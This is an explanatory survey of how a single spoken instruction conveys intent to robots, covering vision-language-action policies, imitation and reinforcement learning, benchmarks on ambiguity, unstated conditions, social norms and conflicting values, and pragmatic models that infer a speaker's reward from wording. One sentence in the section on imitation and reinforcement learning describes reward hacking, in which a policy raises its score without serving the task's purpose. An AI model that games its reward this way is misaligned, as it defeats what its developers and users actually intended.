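# How well a single natural-language instruction conveys intent to robots and other embodied agents

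## How robots take instructions and learn from rewards

Instruction following, in robotics, is the problem of getting a machine with a body to do what a person asks for in ordinary language. The machine may be a physical robot or a simulated one that exists only inside a computer program. Researchers use the term embodied agent for both: a system that perceives and acts through a body. The plainest case is the one-shot instruction, which a person gives once, before the robot moves, with no later question, correction or demonstration. (One-shot learning is a different thing, learning from a single example.)

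Someone at a table who hears "put the mug on the coaster" will probably reach for the nearest mug, take it by the handle, keep it level if there is coffee in it and set it down gently. The instruction itself specifies only an action, two objects and a relation between them. A robot must turn the same six words into several hundred motor commands, and it has to get whatever the speaker took for granted from its training, from the scene or, if it can ask, from the speaker.

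Robots can now carry out requests of roughly this kind. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid, controlled by a Google DeepMind model, that responds to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf" by walking to a table, picking up the can, taking a few steps to the shelves and placing it in the bin, though its movements are still slow. In November 2026 a humanoid running the successor model sorted metal brackets into trays at two Mercedes-Benz plants with 96% success, according to *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (Infobae, 2026). The factory figure measures reliability at one repeated job after some weeks of extra training, so it is weak evidence of how a robot handles a new instruction.

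### Policies and rollouts

The part of the robot that turns perception into movement is the policy: a rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to its next action. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, write the policy of a language-commanded robot as

aₜ = π(oₜ, ℓ; ξ)

where oₜ is the observation at time t, ℓ is the instruction, aₜ is the action and ξ is a random seed. The seed is there because many policies start each prediction from random noise, so that the same scene and the same sentence can lead to different movements on different tries.

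One example is π0.7, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). An observation consists of the positions of the robot's joints and images from up to four cameras, including some images from a few seconds earlier. An action is a command to the joints or to the end effector, the hand or gripper at the end of the arm. The policy predicts 50 actions at a time, called an action chunk. Most of the robots execute 50 commands per second, so a chunk covers one second of movement, but the robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a newer prediction. If moving the mug takes ten seconds, the robot carries out about 500 commands and the policy makes between 20 and 34 predictions.

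A rollout is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and a policy is usually measured by the share of its rollouts that succeed. Chance has a large effect on this share. Park and colleagues reran each of 133 failed simulator rollouts of π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence policy, from the same starting position, changing only the random seed, and 36% succeeded. An improvement that seems to come from better wording may therefore come only from trying again.

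### Imitation and reinforcement learning

There are two main ways to train a policy. In imitation learning, people perform the task with the robot, typically by steering it remotely, while a computer records every observation and action. An annotator labels each recording with an instruction. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible given the observations and the label, which means maximising the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over the recordings. This objective doesn't measure whether the mug reached the coaster. If the demonstrators were good at the task, a policy that reproduces their movements will be too.

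The labels are much less detailed than the movements. Park and colleagues point out that in the standard datasets, each demonstration has a single instruction that applies to all its timesteps. As the arm approached the mug, closed its gripper, and lifted, moved and lowered the mug, the picture would change but the label would remain "put the mug on the coaster". Park and colleagues suspect that a network trained on such data learns to use the words mainly as a name for the task.

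Reinforcement learning replaces the recorded movements with a score. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each piece of behaviour, and the policy improves by trial and error until its rollouts collect as much reward as possible. For the mug, the reward could be 1 at every moment when the mug stands on the coaster and 0 otherwise. The quantity to maximise is the discounted sum of rewards,

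R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

or rather its expected value, the average over many rollouts. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, used γ = 0.99 and rollouts of 30 steps, so a reward at the first step counted in full and the same reward at the last step counted for about three quarters. Discounting favours a robot that gets the mug to the coaster quickly. Nothing in the sum favours a robot that keeps the coffee in the mug, unless someone adds a term for it.

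The main practical difference between the methods is that a demonstration shows how to do a task as well as its goal, while a reward function captures only what its designer, or the data behind it, put into the score. For example, a person who moves a full mug carefully leaves a record of careful movements. Reinforcement learning, however, can find movements that no demonstrator showed. These can include movements that raise the score without serving the purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers also combine the two methods. Ai and colleagues, for example, trained π0.7 partly on recordings of an earlier policy that had improved through reinforcement learning.

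### Vision-language-action models

Most current policies that accept language are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers build a VLA from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. The VLM has already learned what mugs and coasters look like from large collections of pictures and writing. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that this is useful because people describe objects by their appearance, their use or their relation to other objects, often in words that no robot dataset contains. A VLM may well associate "the thing you put under a hot drink" with a coaster, but it must still connect the phrase with one particular cork disc on the table. Roboticists call that step grounding, and a robot can fail at it even when it has the vocabulary and detects objects accurately.

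*ActPrune* (2026) describes a set-up in which a VLA receives one image from a fixed camera, one from a camera on the robot's wrist, and a sentence such as "Pick a towel and place it in the basket". The software divides each image into a grid of small patches, and a vision encoder, a network specialised in images, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The words of the instruction also become tokens. A transformer, the type of network that underlies chatbots, then processes the visual and textual tokens as one sequence, so the word "mug" can affect how the network treats the patches that show a mug.

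The output has to be movement, which a VLM never learned to produce. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes two solutions. One divides the range of each movement into numbered bins, so the model can write an action as a short string of integers, like any other text. Google's RT-2 works this way. This method is simple, but it is slow for long actions because a model with billions of parameters has to generate them piece by piece. The other solution, which π0 uses, adds a smaller network called an action expert. It uses the VLM's internal results to produce a whole chunk of continuous motion, starting from random noise and refining it in a few steps. In π0.7, the action expert accounts for 860 million of about 5 billion parameters, and the VLM accounts for nearly all the rest.

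The user's instruction is sometimes changed before it reaches the VLA. In Google DeepMind's system, as Parada describes it, a VLM receives the request, plans the steps and tracks progress, while a separate VLA moves the robot. π0.7 can also use a planning model, which turns "clean the kitchen" into a series of smaller instructions such as "open the fridge door". Information can then get lost when the planner rewrites the request or when the VLA acts on the result.

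### State variables, pixels and end-to-end learning

A robot or a reward function can receive information about the world in two different forms. One is state variables, which are named physical quantities such as the mug's position, the angle at which it leans, and the force between mug and table. A simulator supplies their exact values because it has to compute them to run. Park and colleagues, for example, read the distance between gripper and object from their simulator to reconstruct what had gone wrong in failed rollouts. With state variables, a reward for placing the mug on the coaster takes a few lines of code, which might check that the base of the mug is within a centimetre of the coaster's centre and that the gripper has let go.

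A robot in a real kitchen gets camera images instead of these numbers. A colour image of 448 by 448 pixels, the size π0.7 uses, is a list of about 600,000 brightness values, none of which directly gives the mug's position. To use the few lines of code on a real robot, someone must first build a perception system that estimates the positions of the mug and the coaster from the image. The alternative is to train a network that computes the answer directly from the image.

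The second approach is end-to-end learning, in which one trained system maps raw input to final output and no engineer specifies an intermediate list of objects and coordinates. VLAs follow this pattern. *Characterizing VLA Models* (2026) traces the path from raw pixels through the vision encoder and the transformer to motor commands, and the network never has to output the mug's location along the way. Systems can be end-to-end to different degrees, though. One in which a planner passes written subtasks to a VLA has a hand-designed interface between the two. Even within π0.7, training does not use the action expert's errors to correct the VLM, which learns from a separate, tokenised version of the task.

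Reward functions can also be end-to-end, with a network that takes an image and an instruction and returns a score. This makes the reward harder to interpret. Anyone can read a rule about one centimetre and object to it, but a network's standard for "on the coaster" is spread over millions of parameters, and people can infer it only from the scores.

### Two routes for an instruction

An instruction can enter a robot's behaviour at two places. The policy can take it as text input when the robot acts, in which case the same network should immediately produce a different movement if the speaker says "plate" instead of "coaster". Or the instruction can go into a reward function, which is then used to train a policy over many rollouts. An engineer or, more recently, a language model may write that function as code, or a network may learn it from examples. The trained policy need not accept text,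 because the instruction was already used to train it.

Bahdanau and colleagues used both routes at once, in a small simulated grid where an agent moves coloured blocks. The policy and a second network, the reward model, both received the instruction and a 56-by-56-pixel image. The reward model estimated the probability that the image showed a finished job, and the policy earned a reward of 1 whenever this estimate exceeded one half. The reward model's positive examples were instructions paired with correctly finished arrangements, and its negative examples were states that the policy had just produced. As the policy improves, more and more of these negative examples are in fact correct. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore discarded the states that the reward model rated highest, and the method worked best when they discarded three quarters. With 990 possible instructions about spatial relations,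 the agent succeeded in 99.5% of its attempts, compared with 99.9% for the best agent trained on a hand-programmed reward.

So a learned reward can nearly match a programmed one, at least in a toy world with a tiny artificial language and, for the best results, more than 100,000 examples. The instruction "a red circle north of a blue square" leaves open whether the two shapes must touch. Bahdanau and colleagues had to decide this before they could program their comparison reward, and they chose immediate adjacency, arbitrarily by their own account. On the text route, what the policy learned in training resolves such ambiguities when the robot acts, whereas on the reward route, whoever writes the reward function or collects its examples resolves them beforehand. The policy then optimises for that reading in every rollout.

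### Missing information and ignored information

When a robot does something other than what the speaker wanted, the instruction may have lacked necessary information. Ai and colleagues point out that "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle. Park and colleagues distinguish what-level instructions, which specify the task and the object ("put the carrot on the plate"), from how-level instructions, which specify the execution, such as the grip or the path ("grasp the carrot by its green end"). "Put the mug on the coaster" contains only what-level information, and even that is incomplete if there are two mugs on the table.

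In other cases the instruction contains the information but the robot does not use it. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a clear example with a real robot arm. Six tasks, four of picking up and two of stacking, shared the same cameras and the same starting arrangement of four objects, so only the sentence indicated which task to do. An existing VLA made the same motion whatever the sentence was and succeeded in none of the tasks. A modified version reached 50% with the original wording and 40% with a paraphrase, so vague sentences cannot explain the failure. The pilot was small, and the VLM inside the policy stayed fixed during training, so its 0% success rate is not an estimate for VLAs in general. According to Ai and colleagues, a common cause is that the robot in the training data always does the same thing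 in a given scene, so a model can copy that behaviour and disregard the language.

The two failures can look identical. Suppose the robot takes the mug by the rim and gets its gripper in the coffee. If the speaker said only "put the mug on the coaster", the information was missing, and a longer instruction or a question from the robot might have prevented the accident. If the speaker said "by the handle" and the robot took the rim anyway, adding more words is unlikely to help, and the remedy is to change how the policy is trained. Researchers can tell the cases apart by keeping the scene fixed and changing only the instruction. The same test applies to reward functions. One derived from the shorter instruction may have no term for spilled coffee, while a reward model given "by the handle" may still score both grips the same.

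## What an instruction leaves unsaid

Even a robot that uses every word of "put the mug on the coaster" has to decide for itself which mug to move, if there are two, and whether "on" means centred on the coaster or only overlapping its edge. It also has to decide whether it may tip the mug, grip it by the rim or push a laptop aside on the way, and when to leave the mug where it is, for instance because somebody is about to drink from it. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that several behaviours satisfy the words but the speaker wants only some of them.

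### Ambiguity and harmless vagueness

Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, divide ambiguous instructions into two classes. In referential ambiguity, the robot cannot work out which objects the speaker means. It has three types:

- Instance ambiguity: the speaker uses only a general name, such as "the mug", and the scene contains several mugs.
- Attribute ambiguity: the speaker adds a subjective or relative adjective that could fit more than one object, as in "the nice mug" or "the large mug". "The largest mug" avoids the problem.
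- Spatial ambiguity: the speaker uses a term that depends on the viewpoint. "The mug to the left of the laptop" is a different mug for someone on the other side of the table.

In execution ambiguity, the object is clear but the verb has several plausible, conflicting meanings. "Deal with the cup" could mean setting it upright, moving it or throwing it away. An instruction is unambiguous if it picks out a single object, or a fixed set of objects, and its verb has no conflicting meanings.

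This taxonomy covers the choice between two mugs, but little else on the list above. If there is one mug and one coaster, "put the mug on the coaster" is unambiguous by this definition, and a robot that spills the coffee on the way has still followed the instruction. The grip, the tilt and the laptop all concern how the robot moves the mug. Whether it should move the mug at all depends on circumstances that the taxonomy doesn't classify.

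Ding and colleagues also count an instruction as ambiguous only if the robot would have to ask for clarification or make a hazardous guess. Their example is a surgeon who asks a robot for "the vial" when the tray holds both a herbal extract and a lethal anaesthetic. They do not count "Clean the table" as ambiguous, because the different ways of cleaning a table do not conflict. One test is whether every reasonable reading would satisfy the speaker, as when someone asks for a mug and there are two identical clean ones.

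This distinction is hard to apply in practice. When Ding and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to write ambiguous instructions, they gave "clean the desk" as an example, since it could mean wiping the surface or removing clutter. Their examples of instance ambiguity include "please pass me the cup" in a room with three cups, whether or not it matters to anyone which cup is chosen. So the labels in their dataset probably track the number of possible readings better than the harm a wrong guess would do.

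### How well models notice ambiguity

The dataset, Ambi3D, contains 22,081 instructions about 703 scanned indoor scenes, and 52.5% of them are ambiguous. Instance ambiguity accounts for nearly half of the ambiguous instructions. The unambiguous ones include decoys that experts wrote to look ambiguous, such as "the chair by the window" in a room with several chairs. Three annotators judged every instruction, and Ding and colleagues kept only those on which all three agreed. This makes the labels reliable, but it removes the borderline cases, which a household robot would still have to handle.

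Ding and colleagues gave ten existing models the scene and the instruction and had them classify the instruction as ambiguous or unambiguous, without any training on the task. They compared these models with their own system, AmbiVer, which finds candidate objects in a video of the room and merges different views of the same object. It then passes the results and an overhead map to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, which classifies the instruction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

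| Model | Instance | Attribute | Spatial | Execution | Unambiguous | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin3D | 7.0 | 9.7 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 94.0 | 48.5 |
| LLaVA-Video | 90.4 | 97.2 | 88.1 | 92.0 | 20.5 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-VL alone | 27.5 | 66.7 | 48.7 | 23.3 | 78.2 | 56.8 |
| LLaVA-3D | 59.6 | 95.6 | 62.9 | 91.0 | 54.3 | 64.2 |
| AmbiVer | 53.6 | 87.6 | 78.1 | 58.6 | 67.7 | 66.2 |

A program that always answered "ambiguous" would score 52.5%, higher than six of the ten existing models. Robin3D labels almost every instruction unambiguous, while LLaVA-Video labels almost every one ambiguous, so neither seems to check the instruction against the scene much. AmbiVer does better largely because it counts objects correctly. When Ding and colleagues removed the step that merges views, its score fell to 58.6%, because one object seen from two angles looked like two. "The mug" is ambiguous only if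 there is a second mug, so a robot has to perceive the scene well before it can tell that an instruction leaves something out.

Training on Ambi3D raised the existing models to between 77% and 83% on held-out scenes. Some of that gain may come from the wording. The prompts for GPT-4o called for adjectives such as "nice" and verbs such as "handle" or "adjust", and a model can learn to recognise these words without looking at the room. The video models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest current models may do better.

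Speakers can also leave the object unnamed. *IntentionNav* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated agents on requests such as "I need something to warm this food", which require the agent to decide that a microwave would help and then find one. Success rates ranged from 18.5% to 28.7%, depending on the type of request.

### Conditions that the speaker does not mention

An instruction can be clear and still be wrong to carry out immediately. *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a simulated household benchmark called DynAfford. In about half of its tasks, every object is ready for use. In the others, an object the robot needs is occupied, used or dirty, such as a microwave that is already running or a cloth that needs washing before it goes in the drawer. The instructions have the same form in both halves and never mention the problem.

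CAPEAM, the strongest of the existing planners tested, completed 37% of the tasks in unfamiliar rooms when the objects were ready and 1.4% when they were not. FILM, another planner, fell from 17% to 1.8%. The hidden condition may not explain the whole drop, because the two halves of the test contain different mixes of objects and the harder half needs extra steps. But one recorded run shows how it can cause a failure. CAPEAM was told to microwave an egg, and it tried to open an occupied microwave and failed. It then turned right and left until the episode ended after 797 steps, although the microwave had become free.

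Chen and colleagues added a module called ADAPT to such planners. Before the robot acts on an object whose condition can change, a vision-language model compares the current view with two reference pictures, one showing the object available and the other showing it unavailable. If the object seems unavailable, a language model chooses a remedy, such as waiting or cleaning, and the robot then resumes the action. With ADAPT, CAPEAM finished the egg task in 206 steps. In a separate comparison on tasks with unavailable objects, ADAPT raised the success rate from 6% to 28%. A simple rule-based method that read every object's true condition from the simulator reached 46%, so much of the remaining difficulty was in recognizing the objects' condition.

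Endo, Honda and Yonetani (2026), in *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions*, examined a subtler case, in which the right response to the same conditions depends on the task. Their example is a supermarket worker told to "carry this basket to the backroom carefully" when an aisle is wet from cleaning, customers are queuing at the checkout and tactile paving for blind people runs along the floor. A robot can usually cross the wet aisle, but one delivering a cup of coffee should go around if it can and otherwise cross rather than abandon the job.

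They built 1,350 route-planning problems in a simulated supermarket, restaurant and hospital, with instructions at three levels of abstraction. Coarse instructions give the task and any deadline or duty, but not how to move. Base instructions add a word such as "safely". Detailed instructions specify the behaviour for each situation, for example "keep off the tactile paving".

Their planner, CoRS, uses a vision-language model to describe each problem region from camera images. A language model then judges whether the region is worth a detour and, for pairs of regions, which one the robot should avoid more. These answers produce a ranking that includes the length of the route as one of its items. Each possible route P gets a list of costs,

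c(P) = (c₁, c₂, …, c_K)

where c_j is the distance the route covers inside regions of rank j, except that the entry at the rank of "length" is the total length. The search compares two routes from c₁ onwards, and the first difference decides. The robot therefore accepts any detour, however long, to avoid a region ranked above length. It crosses a region ranked below length whenever that is shorter.

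CoRS chose the behaviour that Endo and colleagues had recorded as correct in 79% of the problems, while always taking the shortest path scored between 34% and 41%. Where the only question was whether a situation called for a detour, CoRS reached 95% with the coarse instruction. Its most common error was a needless detour, which it made in 38% of the problems where no detour was right, mostly because it lacked relevant facts. For one image, the vision-language model's description included a cleaning sign but not the dry tiles beneath it. When Endo and colleagues replaced the model's descriptions with their own, agreement rose to 95% and needless detours fell to 6%. A stronger language model did not help with the dry tiles. Its output cited a possible film of water too thin to see, and it chose a detour twice as long. These figures measure agreement with three researchers' idea of common sense,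 and the same researchers wrote the replacement descriptions.

Larger models also often fail to follow unstated social conventions. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on 550 simulated scenes in which the model could reach the goal politely or rudely, for example by waiting in a queue or cutting through it. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the unstated norm in only 24.7%. In the tasks about used dishes, they reached the goal 65% of the time but never washed the dishes.

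Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro five general norms retrieved from a large database, but its compliance barely rose, from 21.6% to 24.5%. Describing the relevant objects and their positions, without mentioning any norms, raised it to 67.1%. Evidently, the model had learned the norms but had not connected them to the scene. The description was a strong hint, though, because its writer had already decided which facts mattered.

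Software agents have this problem too. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 language models on 205 everyday phone tasks, with another language model simulating the phone in text. The agents could not ask questions. In one task, the user wants to share a colleague's earphones to listen to a podcast, one earbud each. Each listener would hear only one stereo channel, and the volume balance is set far to the right. Besides connecting the earphones, the agent must therefore change both settings and then restart the podcast, which pauses when the settings change.

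The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. On average it met 73% of the requirements in a scenario, so many of its failures were near misses. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed, so the 48.3% does not show how often such agents fail in ordinary use. The tests date from early 2026, and the models from the year before. The pattern of errors is more informative for robotics than the score. In 156 partly successful attempts, a recurring error was to act on the initial information without looking for further facts, such as a clash in the calendar. Looking may take a robot more effort, since it may have to walk around a table to find what an agent in a text world can learn with one query.

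### Considerations that conflict

Even a well-informed listener may not know what to do when the unstated considerations conflict. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes a robot in a hallway where water has spilled and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could dry the floor before someone slips, or attend to the woman first. People may disagree about which it should do even if they agree on all the facts.

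Han and colleagues' dataset, RobotValues, has 8,707 such scenes, each with a generated picture, some background and several possible actions. Language models wrote the scenes and identified which value each action favours by generating the reactions of the people affected. The researchers tested ten vision-language models that roboticists use. Without further guidance, the models tended to choose actions that favoured safety or fitted in with people's routines, and to neglect privacy. If an owner doesn't mention privacy, the robot will probably neglect it, even if nobody in the household wanted that.

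Naming a value in the prompt did not reliably make the models act on it. They picked a suitable action in 65% to 80% of cases when their usual choice already served the named value, but in only 13% to 25%, about the rate of random choice, when it did not. This was partly because they misjudged which value an action served. But accuracy in these cases stayed below 30% even when they had judged this correctly, so the models were failing to use information that the instruction contained. Han and colleagues then trained one of the models, which has 2 billion parameters, on part of the dataset, and its accuracy in these cases rose from 18% to 78% on the rest. The failure was therefore not a fixed limit of small models, although the test scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes.

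### Why a longer instruction does not close the gap

A more detailed instruction helps, but some of what is missing is hard to put into words. People can pick up a full mug without being able to state the angle of their fingers or the force of their grip. "Gently" covers a range of forces, and the right one depends on the weight and material of the mug. To convey such details, some developers supply a picture of the desired result, called a subgoal image, along with the words.

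A measure from Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, makes clear how much can be absent from an apparently complete instruction. They divide a task into K manipulations, each with an action, an object and a destination, and define coverage as

η = (number of these components that the instruction mentions) / 3K

"Put the mug on the coaster" describes one manipulation and mentions all three components, so it has full coverage (η = 1), even though it contains nothing about the grip, the coffee or the laptop.

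The speaker also cannot foresee every circumstance. Ten conditions that may or may not hold, such as a wet floor or an occupied microwave, can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. General rules shorten the list of cases, but they need exceptions. In one example from Endo and colleagues, a robot carrying a full tray should avoid a wet floor more than a resting person, because a spill would be worse than the noise. A robot that makes noise as it works should avoid the person more than the wet floor. Instructions that covered all this would be as long as a manual, and the speaker would still have to guess which parts would matter that day.

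Robots also make limited use of the extra words. Zhao and colleagues found that stating the exact social rule raised compliance from 24.7% to 63.8%, but the models both followed the rule and reached the goal in only 50.6% of trials. As the guidance became more explicit, the models overlooked the rule less often but more often sacrificed one aim for the other. Xu and Wu tested π0.5, another of Physical Intelligence's policies, on 120 simulated tasks. It succeeded in 38% of attempts when the instruction spelled out every action, object and destination, compared with 23% when the instruction gave only the purpose, as in "I want the objects sorted by color". Most attempts failed even with the detailed instructions, some no doubt because the robot understood the instruction but fumbled the movement.

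### Shared context

People give each other short instructions and usually get what they want, which suggests that the problem lies with robots rather than with short instructions. The data do show that people keep instructions short. Xu and Wu showed 50 people videos of 15 tasks and had them write the instructions they would give another person. The instructions averaged 9.1 words for simple tasks and only 15.8 for tasks with three or more manipulations. As the tasks grew, coverage fell from 0.95 to 0.74, and the share of components named directly, rather than left for the listener to infer from the scene, fell from 0.89 to 0.27. The writers clearly expected human listeners to carry out these instructions correctly, but Xu and Wu did not test whether they would.

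People can follow a short instruction because they get most of the information they need from the setting and from knowledge they share with the speaker. They see the same table, know that spilled coffee can ruin a laptop and can usually guess why someone wants the mug moved. The experiments with written scene descriptions suggest that machines can also use such information. CoRS and Gemini 3 Pro did far better when given the relevant facts, even though the instructions were no more explicit. The objection is right to that extent, and improving perception may help more than lengthening instructions.

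People tend to replace a list of movements with a short collective phrase such as "put all the yellow objects in the left bin", which current robot policies still handle poorly. Xu and Wu found that such phrases lowered π0.5's performance by about 10 percentage points compared with a full list, whereas describing an object in a way that required looking at the scene lowered it by about 3.

Some of the knowledge people share is not visible in the scene. A colleague of many years knows that the blue mug is the speaker's and that a visitor left the white one. A robot that arrived yesterday does not know this, and a sharper camera or a better grasp of social conventions would not help it find out. It would need a record of who used the mugs on earlier mornings, some way of inferring the speaker's purpose from the choice of words, or the chance to ask.

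## Inferring what the speaker wants from what was said

A robot that cannot ask questions can still learn something about what a speaker wants from their choice of words. The command "Put the mug on the coaster" is evidence of the speaker's wishes, since someone with different wishes would probably have said something different. Several research groups have formalized this idea by representing those wishes as an unknown reward function, called the true reward, and working out which reward functions would have led a sensible person to say these words in this situation.

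### Literal and pragmatic listeners

The usual starting point is the Rational Speech Acts model (RSA), which comes from cognitive science. It consists of a literal listener, a speaker who has that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener who reasons about the speaker. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, write the three as

L₀(w | u) ∝ ℒ(u, w)

S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β · U(u, w))

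L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) · P(w)

Here u is the utterance, w is a possible state of the world, and ∝ means that the values must be scaled to add up to 1. The function ℒ(u, w) is 1 if the dictionary meaning of u is true in w, and 0 otherwise. U is how useful the utterance is to the speaker. In the basic model it equals ln L₀(w | u), so an utterance is useful if it leads the literal listener to the truth. The number β sets how reliably the speaker picks the most useful utterance, and P(w) is the probability the listener gave w before hearing u.

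In the standard example, Alice says that she ate some of the cookies. Her sentence is true even if she ate all of them, but most people take it to mean that a few are left. Suppose there were three cookies, Alice can say only "some" or "all", and β = 1. A literal listener who hears "some" assigns probability 1/3 to each of the possibilities that she ate one, two or three cookies, while one who hears "all" is certain that she ate three. If Alice ate all three, "all" therefore has three times the weight of "some" in the speaker formula, so she says "some" with probability 1/4. If she ate one or two, "some" is her only true option. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" gives the three cases weights of 1, 1 and 1/4, which scale to probabilities of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9.

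The probability that Alice ate everything has fallen from 1/3 to 1/9 because there was another sentence she could have used but didn't. With β = 2 it would fall below 1/20, so the strength of the conclusion depends on how carefully the listener thinks Alice chooses her words.

### Instructions and descriptions

Sumers and colleagues apply this model to rewards. Their speaker tries to increase the reward that the listener will collect, rather than the accuracy of the listener's beliefs. The setting is a contextual bandit, a series of separate choices in which no choice affects the options that come next. The options are mushrooms. Each has a colour and a texture, and its reward is the sum of the two feature values:

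R(a, w) = wᵀφ(a)

where φ(a) lists the features of mushroom a and w now stands for the values of the features.

| | Spotted (+1) | Solid (0) | Striped (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (+2) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red (0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue (−2) | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Each patch contains three of the nine mushrooms, so there are 84 possible patches. The speaker knows the values and sees the first patch, but the listener doesn't know the values or which patches will follow.

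The speaker can give an instruction to take a particular mushroom, such as "take the spotted red one". A literal listener takes that mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random, so the instruction is only a partial policy. The speaker can instead give a description, which states the value of one feature, such as "green is +2". A literal listener then rules out every reward function that contradicts the description and favours the mushrooms that look best under the remaining functions.

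Which is better depends on the horizon H, the number of patches that the listener will visit after hearing the utterance. The speaker's utility is

U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

where U_present is the expected reward in the patch the speaker can see and U_future is the average over all possible patches.

Take a first patch with a spotted red, a solid red and a solid blue mushroom, worth 1, 0 and −2. "Take the spotted red one" earns 1 immediately. In a random later patch that mushroom is present only a third of the time, and the average reward is 0.25. "Green is +2" is no help in the first patch, where the listener picks at random and earns −0.33 on average. But 64 of the 84 patches contain a green mushroom, so the description is worth about 1.28 in a random patch. The utilities are then:

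| Patches visited (H) | "Take the spotted red one" | "Green is +2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.87 |

Even the instruction that generalises best, "take the spotted green one", is worth only 0.75 in a random patch.

Sumers and colleagues ran this comparison by computer for all 84 starting patches and horizons from 1 to 10, with every possible utterance available. At H = 1, speakers who could only instruct reached an average reward of 1.75, the theoretical maximum, which is the value of the best mushroom averaged over the 84 patches. Descriptions came close because one feature is often enough to single out the best of three mushrooms, but they fell further behind instructions in larger patches. At long horizons, descriptions were clearly better. In a preliminary version of the work, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward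 design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), speakers with both options used only descriptions once H exceeded 2.

The instruction "Put the mug on the coaster" suits a robot that has one job to do while the speaker watches. A robot that will tidy the same room for a year would learn more from "I can't stand rings on the table".

The pragmatic listener inverts the speaker model to infer the feature values from the utterance. This requires the speaker's horizon, which real speakers rarely state, so Sumers and colleagues also built a listener that considers several horizons and weights each by how well it explains the utterance. Because speakers with a short horizon tend to give instructions, this listener treats an instruction as evidence that the speaker was thinking mainly of the current patch, and it generalises cautiously.

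To test whether the model matches how people talk, 99 participants acted as mushroom guides and advised 28 tourists each, producing 2,772 utterances. Each tourist would visit one, two or four patches, but the guide saw only the first. The guides chose their utterances from menus. As the theory predicts, they mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting a single patch and descriptions to the others.

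After one such utterance, a literal listener earned an average of 0.79 in a random patch, and the pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.94. Both earned much less than the 1.75 that a listener who knew all the values would earn. When the listeners then learned by trial and error over 25 choices, the pragmatic one earned 9.55 points less than it would have by always choosing the best mushroom. The literal one fell short by 10.23 points, and a learner without advice fell short by 12.14.

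Pragmatic reasoning helped only on instructions, where it added 0.42 points, but on descriptions it subtracted 0.07. The model assumes a speaker who cares only about the listener's reward and will exaggerate to increase it, for example by calling spots +2 when they are worth +1. Real participants nearly always gave the true value, so the pragmatic listener treated accurate numbers as possible exaggerations.

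### One instruction, two reward functions

Pragmatic reasoning cannot always recover the reward, even with a perfect model of the speaker. Suppose that a table holds a large blue mug and a small white one, and the speaker says "bring me the large blue mug". Consider two reward functions over the features blue and large:

- w = (1, 0): the speaker wants a blue mug and does not care about size.
- w = (0, 1): the speaker wants a large mug and does not care about colour.

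The large blue mug earns 1 under both reward functions and the small white mug earns 0 under both, so a speaker with either one is equally likely to give this instruction, and a listener who started at 50–50 stays there. The robot can carry out the instruction perfectly. But if the cupboard the next day holds only a small blue mug and a large white one, the two reward functions rank the mugs in opposite order, and the robot can only guess which to choose.

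If a large white mug is also on the table before the speaker says anything, a speaker who wants a blue mug still has only one good option, while one who wants a large mug has two and would ask for the blue one only half the time. The same sentence now favours the first reward function by 1 to 1/2, so its probability rises to 2/3. How much an instruction reveals therefore depends on the options the speaker passed over, and a robot can take these into account only if it has noticed them.

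### Wording as evidence

The wording of an instruction can carry information beyond the requested action. If there are two mugs on a table and the blue one is also the larger, "the blue one" and "the large one" refer to the same mug, but a human listener would probably draw different conclusions about the speaker's taste from each phrase. A model that converts the sentence into an action and then reasons only from the action loses this difference.

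Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, keep it by giving the speaker two motives:

p(u | θ, M) = α · p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) · p_reward(u | θ)

Here θ is the speaker's reward function and M is the set of available options. The first term is high for utterances that get the listener to choose the best option now, and the second is high for utterances that describe the speaker's preferences in general. The listener uses Bayes' rule on this mixture, with α = 0.5, to update its estimate of θ after each utterance.

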